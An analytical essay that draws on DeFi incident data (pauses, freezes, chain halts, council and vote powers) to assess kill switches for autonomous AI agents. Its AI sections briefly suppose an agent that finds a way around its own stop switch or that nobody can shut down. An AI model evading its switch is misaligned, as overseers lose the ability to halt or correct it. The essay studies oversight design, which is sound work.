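# What emergency interventions in DeFi show about kill switches for autonomous AI systems

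## How DeFi protocols are stopped, and why they are compared with AI agents

Decentralised finance (DeFi) consists of financial services, chiefly lending, exchange and transfers between networks, that run as programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. There is no bank or broker as intermediary. The programs handle each transaction within seconds, at any hour, by rules their developers wrote beforehand. They held more than $253 billion at their peak in December 2021, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DeFi (Zhou, Xiong et al., 2022).

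People have nonetheless intervened when something went wrong, by switching off lending markets, blocking thieves' accounts and, a few times, halting a whole blockchain. The ledger is public, so anyone can inspect the timestamps of the attacks and many of the responses. Few other attempts to stop fast automated systems have left such a detailed public record. Stopping AI agents is a newer version of the same problem, and much less evidence about it exists so far.

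### How a lending protocol runs

A DeFi protocol is a set of smart contracts that provides a financial service without an operator approving each transaction. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written whenever someone calls it. It can hold money, pay it out and call other contracts, but it may not legally be a contract. *The Feasibility of a Smart Contract "Kill Switch"* (Seneviratne, 2024) points out that once a smart contract has run, no single party can reverse the result, even if the underlying agreement turns out to be void.

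Aave, a lending protocol, shows how this works. A user who wants to borrow first deposits collateral, some other cryptocurrency worth more than the loan. The contracts have no credit history to go on and no court to turn to, so the surplus has to do the work of trust; Perez, Werner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquidations*, call it a key safety component of DeFi lending. Aave's *Health Factor*, a help page for borrowers, gives the formula that decides whether a loan is safe:

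health factor = (value of the collateral × liquidation threshold) ÷ value of the debt

Aave's token holders set a liquidation threshold, a percentage, for each kind of collateral. In the help page's example, a user deposits $10,000 of ETH, Ethereum's currency, at a threshold of 80% and borrows $6,000. The health factor is then $8,000 (80% of the deposit) ÷ $6,000, or 1.333. Nobody can liquidate the deposit as long as the health factor stays at 1 or above.

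A smart contract cannot look up the market price of the collateral, so it reads one from an oracle, a service that copies prices onto the blockchain. Suppose the oracle reports that ETH has lost a quarter of its value. The deposit is now worth $7,500 and the health factor is exactly 1. At $7,400, the health factor is 0.987 and the loan is open to liquidation, which is the sale of a borrower's collateral, at a discount, to whoever repays the debt. While the health factor is above 0.95, a liquidator may repay up to half of a loan this size, here $3,000, and receives the same value in ETH plus a bonus. If the bonus were 5%, the borrower would keep $4,250 of collateral against $3,000 of debt, and the health factor would rise to about 1.13. But if the deposit falls to $7,125 before anyone acts, the health factor reaches 0.95 and the whole loan is open to liquidation. That is only $375 below the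 value at which the health factor was 1, and a deposit in a volatile currency can lose that much very quickly.

A liquidation happens only when someone calls the contract's liquidation function. Anyone may do so, according to Aave's developer documentation, and the bonus pays them for it. In practice the callers are bots that watch every loan and race to be first, and nobody at Aave carries out the liquidation. People made all their decisions earlier, when developers wrote the code, token holders chose the thresholds and somebody picked the oracle. If the oracle then reports a false price, the contracts act on it as promptly as on a true one.

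Liquidations can also trigger more liquidations, because forced sales push down the price of the collateral and make further loans liquidable (*Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees*, 2026). Perez, Werner and colleagues calculated that a 3% move in one asset's price could expose more than $10 million to liquidation on Compound, another lending protocol. Liquidation is hard on borrowers even in ordinary conditions, because existing designs sell more of the discounted collateral than they need to, as Qin (2021) found in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations*.

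Switching off liquidations in a falling market is a bet that the reported price is false, even if it seems cautious. If so, the stop protects borrowers. But if the price is real, the loans keep losing their backing while liquidations are off, and the protocol ends up with debts that no collateral covers.

Flash loans also affect whether a stop can come in time. A flash loan is a loan without collateral that is taken out and repaid within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower cannot repay, the whole transaction fails and the loan is undone. This lets anyone use up to billions of dollars for the length of the transaction, according to Zhou and colleagues. An attack completed within that transaction is over before a person could read an alert.

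### Forms of intervention

Ethereum, the blockchain that made smart contracts popular, has no built-in way to stop a contract from outside. Seneviratne compared nine blockchain platforms and found that on Ethereum, developers must write any stop mechanism into the contract. Most of the mechanisms described below therefore exist only where someone planned for them in advance.

A pause temporarily switches off some or all of a protocol's functions. It can be as simple as one true-or-false variable in the code, which the sensitive functions check before they run. More complex versions stop and restart the functions in phases, with different people allowed to take each step.

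A freeze blocks particular accounts or assets while the rest of the system keeps running. Tether and Circle, the companies behind the two best-known dollar-pegged tokens, can each freeze tokens by adding the address that holds them to a list of blocked addresses.

An emergency upgrade changes the protocol's rules. Users of an upgradeable protocol interact with a proxy, a contract that passes their calls to a second contract containing the logic. Whoever controls the proxy can point it to a new logic contract. This lets developers fix bugs even though deployed contracts can't be edited. It is also the broadest of these powers, because the new logic can be entirely different from the old.

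Permanent shutdown is rarer. An Ethereum contract could include a self-destruct function that sends its remaining money to a chosen address and removes its code, though Seneviratne reported in 2024 that abolishing the function had already been proposed. MakerDAO, the protocol behind the dollar-pegged token DAI, had a more orderly emergency shutdown that would have unwound every position and returned the collateral to users. The protocol, now called Sky, has since retired the mechanism. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) interpret its retirement as a sign that such last resorts are hard to maintain, because someone might trigger one maliciously and unwinding everything takes immense coordination.

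A chain halt needs no code in the contract. Validators, the operators whose computers add new blocks of transactions to the ledger, agree to stop adding them, and every application on the chain stops. The validators of BNB Chain did this in October 2022, during an attack on the bridge that carried assets between its networks. The halt also blocked transactions by people who had nothing to do with the bridge.

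All of these are for containment, which means stopping further loss. Recovery, or getting stolen money back, is a separate job that often needs a separate power. To recover the money stolen in 2016 from The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contract, the Ethereum community resorted to a hard fork, in which its members moved together to a changed version of the blockchain.

### Who may intervene

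The simplest holder of such a power is a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of its keyholders sign. The Ethereum whitepaper (2014) gives the example of an account that needs two of three signatures. A security council is a small delegated body that can act in an emergency without waiting for a general vote, normally under a mandate that defines its powers. In a token vote, holders of the protocol's governance token decide, typically with votes in proportion to their holdings, so anyone with enough money can buy influence over the outcome.

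Many protocols add a timelock, a mandatory delay between approving a change and carrying it out, so that users who dislike the change have time to withdraw their money. During an attack, the same delay gives the attacker more time, so a protocol that wants a fast pause has to exempt somebody from the timelock.

Elem and Talmon sort these arrangements along two axes. Scope is how much an intervention stops, and authority is who may trigger it. Five scopes and three kinds of authority give fifteen cells:

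| Scope | Fixed keyholders | Delegated body | Collective vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Keyholders halt the chain | A council coordinates a halt | The community adopts a fork |
| Asset | The issuer freezes a token | A bridge board blocks a token | A vote changes the token's rules |
| Protocol | Administrators pause everything | A security council pauses everything | A vote pauses or winds up the protocol |
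| Module | Administrators disable one function | Guardians pause one function | A vote switches one function off |
| Account | Keyholders freeze an address | A council quarantines addresses | A vote authorises action against named addresses |

Liqwid, another lending protocol, belongs in the first column. A March 2024 proposal gave its core team a "kill switch" that needs a single signature and is meant to halt the markets within 5 to 15 minutes if an oracle fails. Aave's protocol guardians, who hold a time-limited power to pause one market or the whole protocol, belong in the second. MakerDAO belongs in the third because it put emergency changes to a vote in March 2023, when USDC, Circle's dollar-pegged token, lost its peg.

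Interventions lower in the table affect fewer bystanders, but they require better evidence and more precise tools, because someone has to identify the function or address at fault. Decisions further to the right are easier to defend but take longer to reach.

The columns are less distinct than they look. A council usually acts through a multisig, as Aave's guardians do, and differs from a fixed set of keyholders only in having a mandate and some accountability, both of which vary in degree. Validators are even harder to classify. Elem and Talmon classify the BNB Chain halt as an action by fixed keyholders, but they attribute the 2025 refusal by validators on another blockchain, Sui, to process a thief's transactions to a delegated body. Both choices are defensible, but any comparison of how the three kinds of authority performed depends on such classifications.

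A power to intervene also reduces trust in a protocol and exposes it to attack, even if nobody ever uses the power. Elem and Talmon describe a paradox in which communities demand intervention during a crisis but at other times regard the same power as a back door. Attackers also have a reason to steal a key that can stop a protocol. Some legislators think the power is worth having despite these drawbacks. Under the European Union's Data Act, as Seneviratne describes it, those who deploy smart contracts for data sharing must make sure that the contracts can be terminated or interrupted.

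### AI agents and the kill switch

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or other systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes its operation as a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and repeats. An agent runs commands that a chatbot might only suggest. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, used a stricter test for inclusion. A product had to do most of a task without the user's input, use tools at least three times in sequence on its own, have write access to a computer, and handle loosely worded instructions.

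A kill switch lets people halt a running AI system, wholly or in part, with or without its cooperation. The idea comes from industry. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) places it in the same tradition as emergency-stop buttons and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor, where the power to halt lies outside the machine. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) thinks the term does harm because it makes stopping sound as simple as flipping a mechanical switch. He wants designers to settle what can be interrupted, who has the authority, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. The DeFi pause somewhat supports his view, because the switch is a single variable and nearly all the difficulty lies in deciding who may flip it and when.

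DeFi protocols are compared with AI agents first because both can act faster than people can respond. A liquidation bot finishes before anyone at the protocol has noticed a price move, and an agent can delete files or send payments while its user is looking at something else. According to Computer Weekly's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, it is harder for people to intervene before a failure when agents act on their own.

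DeFi and AI agents are also promoted in similar ways. An early abstract of Ethereum's whitepaper, *A Next-Generation Smart Contract and Decentralized Application Platform*, described the possibility of autonomous entities that operate "without any central control whatsoever". Developers of AI agents likewise offer products that work with little human involvement. Staufer and colleagues found that two of the five browser agents in their survey, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task had begun. Of all 30 products surveyed, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop, and four that run autonomously had none documented. On some business platforms the only option was to stop every agent at once, which in Elem and Talmon's terms is a protocol-wide pause. The survey relied on what developers had published by the end of 2025 and did not test whether the stops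 work.

Neither field has entirely lived up to the promise that nobody would need an override, and the override is nearly as old as that promise. Another early version of the whitepaper, *Ethereum*, uses a shared treasury as its sample contract, in which one party "can shut off" the other's withdrawals.

The two kinds of system have also begun to overlap. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (2025) argues that agents with crypto wallets create dangers that agents with ordinary money do not, and recommends kill switches for any smart contract that an agent deploys. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) considers the worst case, an agent that nobody can shut down and that may have its own wallet. Proposals for controlling agents have also begun to resemble financial safeguards. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for circuit breakers,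 like the automatic halts on stock exchanges, in markets where AI agents trade with one another. These would start by raising costs or limiting the rate of requests for particular agents, and end by pausing all non-essential activity. DeFi protocols developed a similar range of interventions, from narrow to broad, through a series of thefts.

Whether DeFi's experience is a useful guide to stopping AI agents depends on four questions. The first is whether the stop was triggered in time, since most protocols under attack paused late or not at all. The second is who held the power to stop the protocol, and whether anyone else gained it. The third is whether the override itself did harm. The fourth is whether the lessons apply to an AI agent, which, unlike a smart contract, may find a way around its own switch.

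## Incident datasets: how often a stop existed, was used and came in time

Zhou and colleagues studied 181 incidents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain between April 2018 and April 2022, and reported that most protocols under attack paused late or not at all. Elem and Talmon's dataset is larger and runs to 2026, and its results look far more encouraging. Where fixed keyholders could act, they typically contained the incident in about half an hour. The two teams started timing at different moments, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

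### Pauses from 2018 to 2022

Zhou and colleagues took incidents from three public lists of hacks and searched each victim's website, social media and forum for signs of an emergency pause. They counted 183 victims, slightly more than the number of incidents, presumably because some attacks hit more than one protocol. Of these victims, 87 (47.5%) had a pause, and 51 of the 87 used it within 48 hours.

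| Time from start of incident to pause | Protocols | Running share of the 87 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 1 | 1% |
| 1 to 6 hours | 24 | 29% |
| 6 to 12 hours | 11 | 41% |
| 12 to 24 hours | 7 | 49% |
| 24 to 48 hours | 8 | 59% |
| No pause within 48 hours | 36 | |

The paper's percentages for these intervals are shares of the 51 protocols that paused, although they are labelled as shares of 87. This makes the response look quicker than it was. Among the 51, the median pause came between 6 and 12 hours after the incident began. Among all 87 that could have paused, the median is over 24 hours. The larger group is the fairer test of the pause as a safeguard because it includes the 36 protocols that had a pause but got no protection from it because they didn't use it.

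The counts depend on what teams announced, so an unannounced pause would be recorded as no pause. That probably didn't happen often, because users notice when they can't withdraw their money.

Zhou and colleagues also counted the attacks in which defenders had any time to act before money was lost. Many attackers first publish their own smart contract on the blockchain and then call it to carry out the theft. Zhou and colleagues call the gap between these two steps the rescue time frame. During this gap, anyone can inspect the attacker's code, and nothing has been stolen yet. They found such a gap in 103 attacks (56%), and the longest lasted about 25 days.

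Some of these 56% of thefts may still have been fast, because the whole theft can fit into one transaction once the attacker calls the contract. The figure also leaves out some attacks that a pause could have interrupted, because a thief with a stolen key needs no contract and may drain an account over many transactions.

The gaps were mostly short. For attacks on a protocol's financial design, such as its reliance on a price that someone can manipulate, the average was one hour with a standard deviation of 4.1 hours. A spread that wide suggests that a few long gaps raised the average and that the typical gap was well under an hour. To use a gap, a defender would have had to recognise hostile code and pause the protocol before anything had gone wrong, and Zhou and colleagues knew of no tool that could do this in time. At least 18 incidents also involved Flashbots, a service that passes transactions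 privately to the operators who assemble blocks. An attacker who uses such a service can keep the public from seeing the transactions beforehand. In six of the 18 or more incidents, trading bots chasing a profit from the attack appear to have sped it up.

The same paper gives some evidence that speed matters. It uses a structural equation model, which combines measured quantities into a few underlying factors and estimates how these affect one another. One factor, "reactive defence", combined the time taken to pause with whether the team disclosed the incident, and harm was lower where this factor was stronger. Another, "preventive defence", combined earlier audits with having a pause at all, and had no clear effect (p = 0.21). A pause plausibly helps only when someone uses it quickly, but because each factor combines two things, the model can't show whether fast pausing or disclosure accounts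 for the lower harm. The paper also warns that its sample was small.

### Interventions from 2016 to 2026

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents to test a model of the drawbacks and benefits of emergency powers. They set aside ten collapses that a pause would not have helped, including those of the exchange FTX and the currency Terra, which together accounted for $61.8 billion in losses. They also excluded 94 other cases, such as phishing and "rug pulls", where insiders run off with users' money. The remaining 601 incidents were technical exploits, with losses of $9.6 billion, in which an emergency mechanism could in theory have been used.

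Someone intervened in 130 of the 601 incidents, or 22%, which is close to the 28% of victims in Zhou and colleagues' dataset that paused within two days (51 of 183). The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Elem and Talmon count chain halts and account freezes as well as pauses, and their 471 incidents without an intervention may include both protocols that had no switch and protocols that failed to use one.

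The 130 incidents were also much larger than the rest, with an average loss of $58 million against $4.4 million. Together they account for $7.51 billion, or 78% of the eligible losses. People may be more willing to intervene when a lot of money is at stake. Large incidents may also be written up more often, so that more of their interventions are on record.

Official post-mortems, security databases and forum discussions were enough to verify the timing, authority, scope and outcome of 52 interventions. Nearly all the paper's performance results come from these cases. Two versions of the paper give different success rates, and the table shows both. The case counts and the amounts of money protected correspond to the rates in the fourth column.

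| Authority | Cases | Typical time to containment | Average success | Average success, other version | Money protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed keyholders | 37 | About 30 minutes | 39.1% | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| Delegated body | 8 | 60 to 90 minutes | 48.6% | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
| Collective vote | 6 | Days to weeks | 73.2% | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

Elem and Talmon also compared narrow interventions, aimed at an account or a single function, with broad ones that stopped a protocol or a network. The narrow ones had a mean success rate of 43.5% and a median time of 90 minutes, compared with 40.4% and 114 minutes for the broad ones.

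### Why the timings differ

Only one protocol out of 87 paused within an hour in the older data, whereas the typical keyholders in the newer data had contained the incident within half an hour. Some of this improvement may be real. Zhou and colleagues blamed slow pauses on the lack of tools for detecting attacks, and such tools have since come into use. For example, when an attacker hit the exchange protocol Balancer in November 2025, its team paused some of its pools after the monitoring firm Hypernative detected the attack.

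Selection probably explains some of it too. The 52 verified cases are 40% of the known interventions and 9% of the eligible incidents. A case is included only if somebody intervened and left a timeline good enough to check. Teams that responded well have more reason to publish one than teams that noticed the theft late. Protocols that had a pause but never used it have no response time, so they are missing from the medians, though Zhou and colleagues kept them in the count.

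The clock matters most. The time an attacker has can be split into three parts:

time exposed = attack to first alert + alert to decision + decision to execution

Zhou and colleagues measured all three together, from the start of the incident to the pause. Elem and Talmon started measuring at the first credible alert. Even their "time-to-detect" runs from that alert until somebody triggers containment, so their figures leave out the period when nobody knew about the attack.

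The delay before anyone notices an attack can be by far the longest part of the response time. The theft of about $625 million from the Ronin bridge in March 2022 went undetected for six days. If the bridge's operators had stopped everything 30 minutes after the first alert, Elem and Talmon's method would give a response time of 30 minutes, which is typical for keyholders. Zhou and colleagues' method would give more than 144 hours and list Ronin among the victims that failed to pause within 48 hours. Both figures would be correct, but the first counts only from the alert, while the second counts from the theft and so measures how much time the thieves had.

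Elem and Talmon may not have applied their definition uniformly. They date the start of the 2024 exploit of the lending protocol Radiant Capital to 15:46 and its containment to no later than 17:40. The interval is 114 minutes, the same as their median for broad interventions. If Radiant is the median case, they timed it from the start of the attack rather than from an alert. The match could be a coincidence, but with so few cases, a handful of inconsistent starting points would be enough to move the median.

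The 52 cases show how long people take to respond once they know about an attack. A council needs perhaps an hour more than a group of keyholders. That is a small delay to accept for some accountability if an attack goes unnoticed for six hours, but a large one if an alarm goes off in the first minute. The delay before the alert could easily be added to the dataset, because the blockchain records when each attack began and only the time of the alert has to come from a post-mortem.

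Two newer datasets don't record whether or when anyone paused the protocol. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* (Bundi, 2026) combines seven public sources into 1,075 loss events between February 2020 and May 2026, and examines whether protocols and depositors take such losses into account. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) documents 135 incidents from the first half of 2026, and examines what security audits had covered.

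*TxBench* (2026), a collection of attack transactions for testing automatic detectors, combines the 1,850 transactions cited in two large incident databases. Only 197 of them, or 11%, appear in both, which suggests how incomplete the public record is. One database starts in 2017 and the other in 2023, which limits the overlap. They may also cite different transactions from the same attack, so the overlap in incidents is probably greater. Still, a rate such as "22% of eligible incidents" depends heavily on which lists a researcher started from. Bundi found more than one source for only half of his events.

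### Whether votes, councils or keyholders work best

Elem and Talmon find that votes, the slowest method, have the highest average success and the fastest method has the lowest, which is the reverse of what one would expect. They note that votes mostly dealt with network-wide changes such as forks and recoveries, where success meant legitimacy and getting the money back rather than speed, and they do not conclude that votes stop attacks better.

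That concession means the three rates can't be compared, because they measure different tasks. After the theft from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, validators froze $162 million by refusing to process the thief's transactions. A later vote authorised its recovery. Gnosis Chain's fork in December 2025 likewise recovered $9.4 million that was already frozen. The two recoveries total $171 million, almost exactly the $0.17 billion that the paper credits to votes. Nearly all the money that votes "protected" may therefore have been safe before anyone voted, in which case a vote could take a month without putting it at risk.

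The success rates are fragile too. They must be averages of a separate percentage for each case, probably the share of the endangered money that was saved, because a simple count of successes in five cases could give 80% or 100% but not 87.8%. One version of the paper has six vote cases with an average of 73.2%, and the other has five with an average of 87.8%. In both versions the scores add up to about 439, so the simplest explanation is that one case with a score of zero was removed from the vote column. The keyholders' average drops from 39.1% to 38.0%, which is about what one extra zero there would cause. If so, moving one failure between columns raised the voting average by almost 15 percentage points.

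Such moves are hard to avoid because the categories overlap, as with the validators of BNB Chain and Sui. There are only eight delegated cases, so one large incident like Sui can determine how councils compare with everyone else.

Even a larger sample would not by itself show how much the type of authority matters, because nobody assigned authority at random. A protocol that holds a lot of money may be more likely to have both a council and a paid monitoring service, and the monitoring, rather than the council, could be saving it. Keyholders face the sudden thefts in which much of the money is gone before they can sign anything, so their 39% might be a good result for those attacks. Testing this would require comparing similar attacks on similar protocols under different authorities, and 52 cases are too few for that.

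Ranking by money protected changes the order again. Delegated councils come first, with $0.88 billion from eight cases, although keyholders acted more than four times as often. Keyholders are still the fastest, and votes have the highest average success. A caption in the paper describes keyholders as more reliable than councils at halting exploits, but the paper's own success rates contradict this.

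Elem and Talmon conclude only that narrow interventions do no worse than broad ones, a weaker claim that is better supported. Average success in the two groups differs by 3.1 percentage points. With 52 cases, the smaller group has at most 26, so changing one case from complete failure to complete success would move its average by nearly four points. The figures don't prove that narrow stops work better. Someone who freezes a single account must also already know which account to freeze, and incidents where that is clear may be easier to contain.

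The study used the breadth of an intervention as a stand-in for the disruption it could cause, and did not directly measure how far narrow stops spare bystanders. It therefore assumes rather than shows that narrow stops cause less disruption.

### What a few very large losses imply

A small share of incidents accounts for most DeFi losses. In Elem and Talmon's data, fewer than 50 of the 601 eligible incidents account for about 80% of the losses. Bundi reports a mean loss of $8.79 million and a median of $0.50 million. Gattermayer and colleagues put losses in the first half of 2026 at $940 million, of which $577 million came from two incidents, at Kelp DAO and Drift Protocol.

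Elem and Talmon go further and say the losses follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.33. In a power law, the number of incidents falls by a fixed factor each time the size of the loss doubles. If 1.33 is the exponent for the share of losses above a given size, there would be about 2.5 times as many losses above $10 million as above $20 million, and about 2.5 times as many above $20 million as above $40 million. The frequency falls so slowly that very large losses remain a realistic possibility.

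As support, they cite a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with a p-value below 0.001, which would ordinarily be evidence against the fit. The test finds the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data, and the p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the curve were correct. The gap here is 0.150, so at some size of loss, the curve misstates the share of incidents with smaller losses by 15 percentage points. With 601 incidents, a gap of about 0.06 would be enough to reject the curve at the usual 5% level. A power law may still describe the largest losses, often the only part of the data where one fits, but this test is no evidence for it.

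Bundi's analysis is more careful and less conclusive. He fitted only the largest losses in each of seven sectors, between 20 and 51 per sector. He compared a curve with a power-law tail to a lognormal, a skewed curve whose tail eventually thins out faster. The data could not distinguish between the two in any sector. For bridges, the best estimate was a tail so heavy that the average loss would never settle, however many incidents one collected. Without a cap on losses, this model implies that a very bad year could cost bridges 673 times all the money they hold, so Bundi caps each loss at the holdings of the largest protocol in the sector. The worst-case estimate for bridges therefore depends more on the size of deposits than on past losses.

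The case for being able to stop a protocol holds whichever curve is right. The Ronin theft, at $624 million in Bundi's data, equals about 1,250 median losses, which is more than the number of events in his dataset. In the first half of 2026, emergency powers that prevented only the two largest losses would have saved $577 million, compared with $363 million for powers that prevented all the others. Judged by the number of incidents stopped, the powers that saved more would look almost useless.

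An average success rate that weights every case equally can therefore be badly misleading about the value of a stop. That value depends on whether the stop works in the rare incident that threatens most of the money, and even a long record of small incidents may provide little evidence about that. It also depends on timing. If the thief takes everything in one transaction, a pause five minutes later saves nothing, however much money was at stake.

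Better auditing is unlikely to make such powers unnecessary. Gattermayer and colleagues found public audits from before the attack for 68 of their 135 incidents. In 46 of these, the attacker got in through something no audit had covered, such as a signing key, a website or a later version of the code. Those 46 incidents caused 94% of the losses across the 68, or 72% excluding Kelp DAO and Drift. Two of the three authors work for ack3, a company that sells security reviews. Their data also cover only protocols that were attacked, so they can't show how many attacks the audits prevented.

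A pause can also help after the first theft is over, because attackers copy exploits. *GenDetect* (2026), a study of imitation attacks, counted more than 750 attacks in three years that repeated an already disclosed exploit. Over 37% of the original attacks were copied two to ten times. Bundi's monthly counts are consistent with copying, since they vary much more than they would if incidents were independent, but he does not test whether copying is the reason.

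In May 2021 an attacker took $45 million from PancakeBunny, a protocol that invests its users' deposits. Within about two weeks, similar attacks hit Autoshark, MerlinLab and PancakeHunny, three protocols that Zhou and colleagues describe as copycats of PancakeBunny. Pausing PancakeBunny could not have protected the other three. Their own teams would have had to recognise the shared weakness and switch off the affected functions before an attack, and they had days rather than minutes to do so.

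## Case reports on triggers: which alarms led to a stop in time

The datasets record when people stopped a protocol but rarely how the alarm reached them. Reports on single attacks fill some of that gap. The most detailed one comes from Chainflip, an exchange for trading assets between blockchains. During a theft in November 2026, its monitor posted a warning within eight minutes, but the first responder didn't come online for another hour.

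The table below covers six attacks, with clock times in UTC. Besides Chainflip, Radiant and Balancer, it includes Cork, a protocol that runs several separate markets; THORChain, which, like Chainflip, exchanges assets between blockchains; and a vault that the firm K3 Capital ran to earn a return on deposits. Dashes mark details missing from the accounts cited in this section.

| Attack | First theft | First alert | Decision | Stop | Loss before the stop | Loss after the stop |
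|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiant, October 2024 | 15:46 | – | – | By 17:40 | About $50 million in all | – |
| Cork, May 2025 | – | – | – | About an hour after the alert | One market drained | Limited |
| Balancer, 3 November 2025 | By 07:46 | 07:46 | 08:06 | 08:07, newer pools only | More than $100 million in all | – |
| THORChain, 15 May 2026 | – | – | – | Within 8 minutes | About $10.7 million | None from the other vaults |
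| K3 Capital, 18 November 2026 | – | – | – | 40 minutes after the first theft | Nearly all of $3.43 million | Almost nothing left to take |
| Chainflip, 21 November 2026 | 06:41 | 06:49 | 08:10 (new keys), 08:22 (pause) | 08:22 (new keys), by 08:31 (pause) | About $12.0 million | About $0.6 million |

In all six cases the thieves got away with some funds, which is partly why anyone wrote about the attacks. A team whose monitor blocks an attack before any money moves has no victims who expect an explanation, and a team that pauses over a false alarm has little reason to publicize it. The cases can therefore show how long a stop took and what happened after an alarm, but not how many attacks each kind of trigger prevents or how many of its alarms are false.

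### A timely alarm and an expired pause

On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer on nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Balancer's users trade against pools, which are shared stocks of tokens priced by a formula. The code for one type of pool rounded some amounts in the wrong direction. Each error was tiny, but the attackers made more than 65 small trades in a row, which compounded the errors until the pool's own tokens were far too cheap, according to Check Point Research's *How an Attacker Drained 128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*.

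Most of these trades ran while the attackers were deploying their contract, so almost no time passed between its publication and the theft. According to a summary of Balancer's statement by ForkLog, a crypto news site, the proceeds first went to internal accounts within Balancer, and the attackers then withdrew them in separate transactions. Anyone able to block those withdrawals would have had a second chance to save the money.

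Check Point Research's system flagged the attack within minutes, and Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) quoted warnings from two other security firms, PeckShield and Cyvers. The alarm that led to the pause came from Hypernative, whose monitoring system was connected to Balancer's emergency controls. According to Crypto Radar News (2025), the first detection came 20 minutes before those controls triggered at 08:06. By 08:07, all of the newer pools of this type, known as v6, were paused across the affected networks. Rekt's *Balancer* gives the same intervals.

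Accounts differ on whether this pause was automatic. ForkLog reported that Hypernative's system suspended the pools automatically, while Elem and Talmon write that the team triggered the pause after Hypernative's detection. The times suggest that the pause was partly automatic. Twenty minutes is a long time for software to act on its own alert, unless it was set to wait for stronger evidence, and one minute is a short time for people to pause pools on several networks by hand. If so, automation saved time in carrying out the decision but not in making it.

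It is hard to say how much money the pause saved. Check Point Research estimated that the whole drain took less than 30 minutes. If so, at most nine minutes of it remained when the v6 pools stopped. But at 10:12, two hours after the pause, Bloomberg was still reporting a warning that money was leaving. ForkLog reported that the v6 pools did avoid heavy losses.

The older v5 pools had the same flaw, but nobody could pause them because their pause window had expired. Balancer had built these pools so that an emergency pause was possible only during this fixed period.

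Elem and Talmon explain that the windows expired by design, so that the pools would eventually become immutable, meaning that nobody could interfere with them. With an expiry date in the contract, the need to trust keyholders and the risk of a stolen key both end on a known day, and the developers can't go back on it later. The developers may also have expected most bugs to show up early, in which case the power to pause would exist while the code was most dangerous and lapse once it had been tested in use.

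But years of safe operation turned out to be weak evidence of safety. The rounding error had done no harm only because nobody had found a profitable way to use it. According to Rekt, the old contracts were still processing millions of dollars, so the possible loss had not shrunk with age. A window that stayed open while a pool held a lot of money would have matched the risk better than one that closed on a fixed date. But the largest pools might then never have become immutable, which was the purpose of closing the window.

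Balancer's next version, V3, restricts who may use emergency powers and for what, rather than when. Elem and Talmon describe an emergency committee with explicit limits on its mandate. Users have to keep trusting the committee, but it can still act when an old bug comes to light.

Other organisations could still act against the theft after the windows had expired. MEXC's *Balancer* (2025) lists several responses: the blockchain Berachain suspended its whole network, another blockchain, Sonic, froze related addresses, and StakeWise, which issues one of the stolen tokens, recovered about 5,041 of those tokens. Berachain's suspension also affected users of unrelated applications, and was much broader than the switch Balancer's developers had given up to make their pools more trustworthy.

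### Warnings that nobody acted on

Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the times of many events to the second. It is also more believable than most victims' accounts because it includes two warnings that the team missed.

Up to 150 validators jointly hold the keys to Chainflip's vaults, and 100 of them must take part in signing a transfer. On 20 November the attacker registered as a new validator. The account never joined the active group, but once it was registered, the other validators accepted network connections from it. Chainflip believes the attacker then used a flaw in third-party networking software to run code on validators' machines and copy their shares of the key, but has not yet confirmed every step. With enough shares, the attacker could sign transfers without the network's involvement.

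At 06:41 the next morning, a Saturday, the attacker took 122.86 bitcoin, worth about $7.1 million according to The Block's *Chainflip's losses climb to $12 million after protocol discloses 122.9 BTC theft* (2026). The automated warning appeared in an internal channel at 06:49. The team was still evaluating the monitor, which had produced false positives, and had not yet connected it to the system that calls out staff. At 07:11 the attacker emptied the Ethereum vault, which held about $4.86 million. A second warning at 07:19 went unanswered for the same reason.

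At 07:41 a team member raised the alarm in the team's chat. Nine minutes later, a Chainflip user reported the theft through the incident response system, and the first responder was online within two and a half minutes. The user's report was the last of four signals, the earliest of which had produced no result in an hour, but it went through a system built to get someone's attention.

Connecting the monitor to that system might not have saved the Ethereum vault, though. After the user's report, the team needed 31 minutes to get someone online, decide to force a change of signing keys and bring the new keys into use. If the team had started at the first warning and taken just as long, it would have finished at 07:20, nine minutes after the theft.

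More than half of that time, about 17 minutes, passed between the responder's arrival and the proposal to change the keys. To beat the attacker, the team would have had to decide in about eight minutes, which is feasible with a plan for exactly this alarm but difficult if people first have to work out what is going on. Even a quick change of keys might have failed, because the attacker could have noticed it and taken the Ethereum money at once, or copied the new key shares from the same machines.

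Chainflip had an understandable reason not to trust its monitor. Suppose a monitor checks a vault every ten minutes and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. It makes about 52,600 checks a year, which produces about five false alarms. If a real theft happens once every two years, roughly nine in ten alarms are false, even with such a low error rate. If every alarm paused the protocol automatically, customers would be needlessly locked out about five times a year. Calling an engineer needlessly does much less harm, so a monitor that is too unreliable to pause a protocol may still be reliable enough to alert staff.

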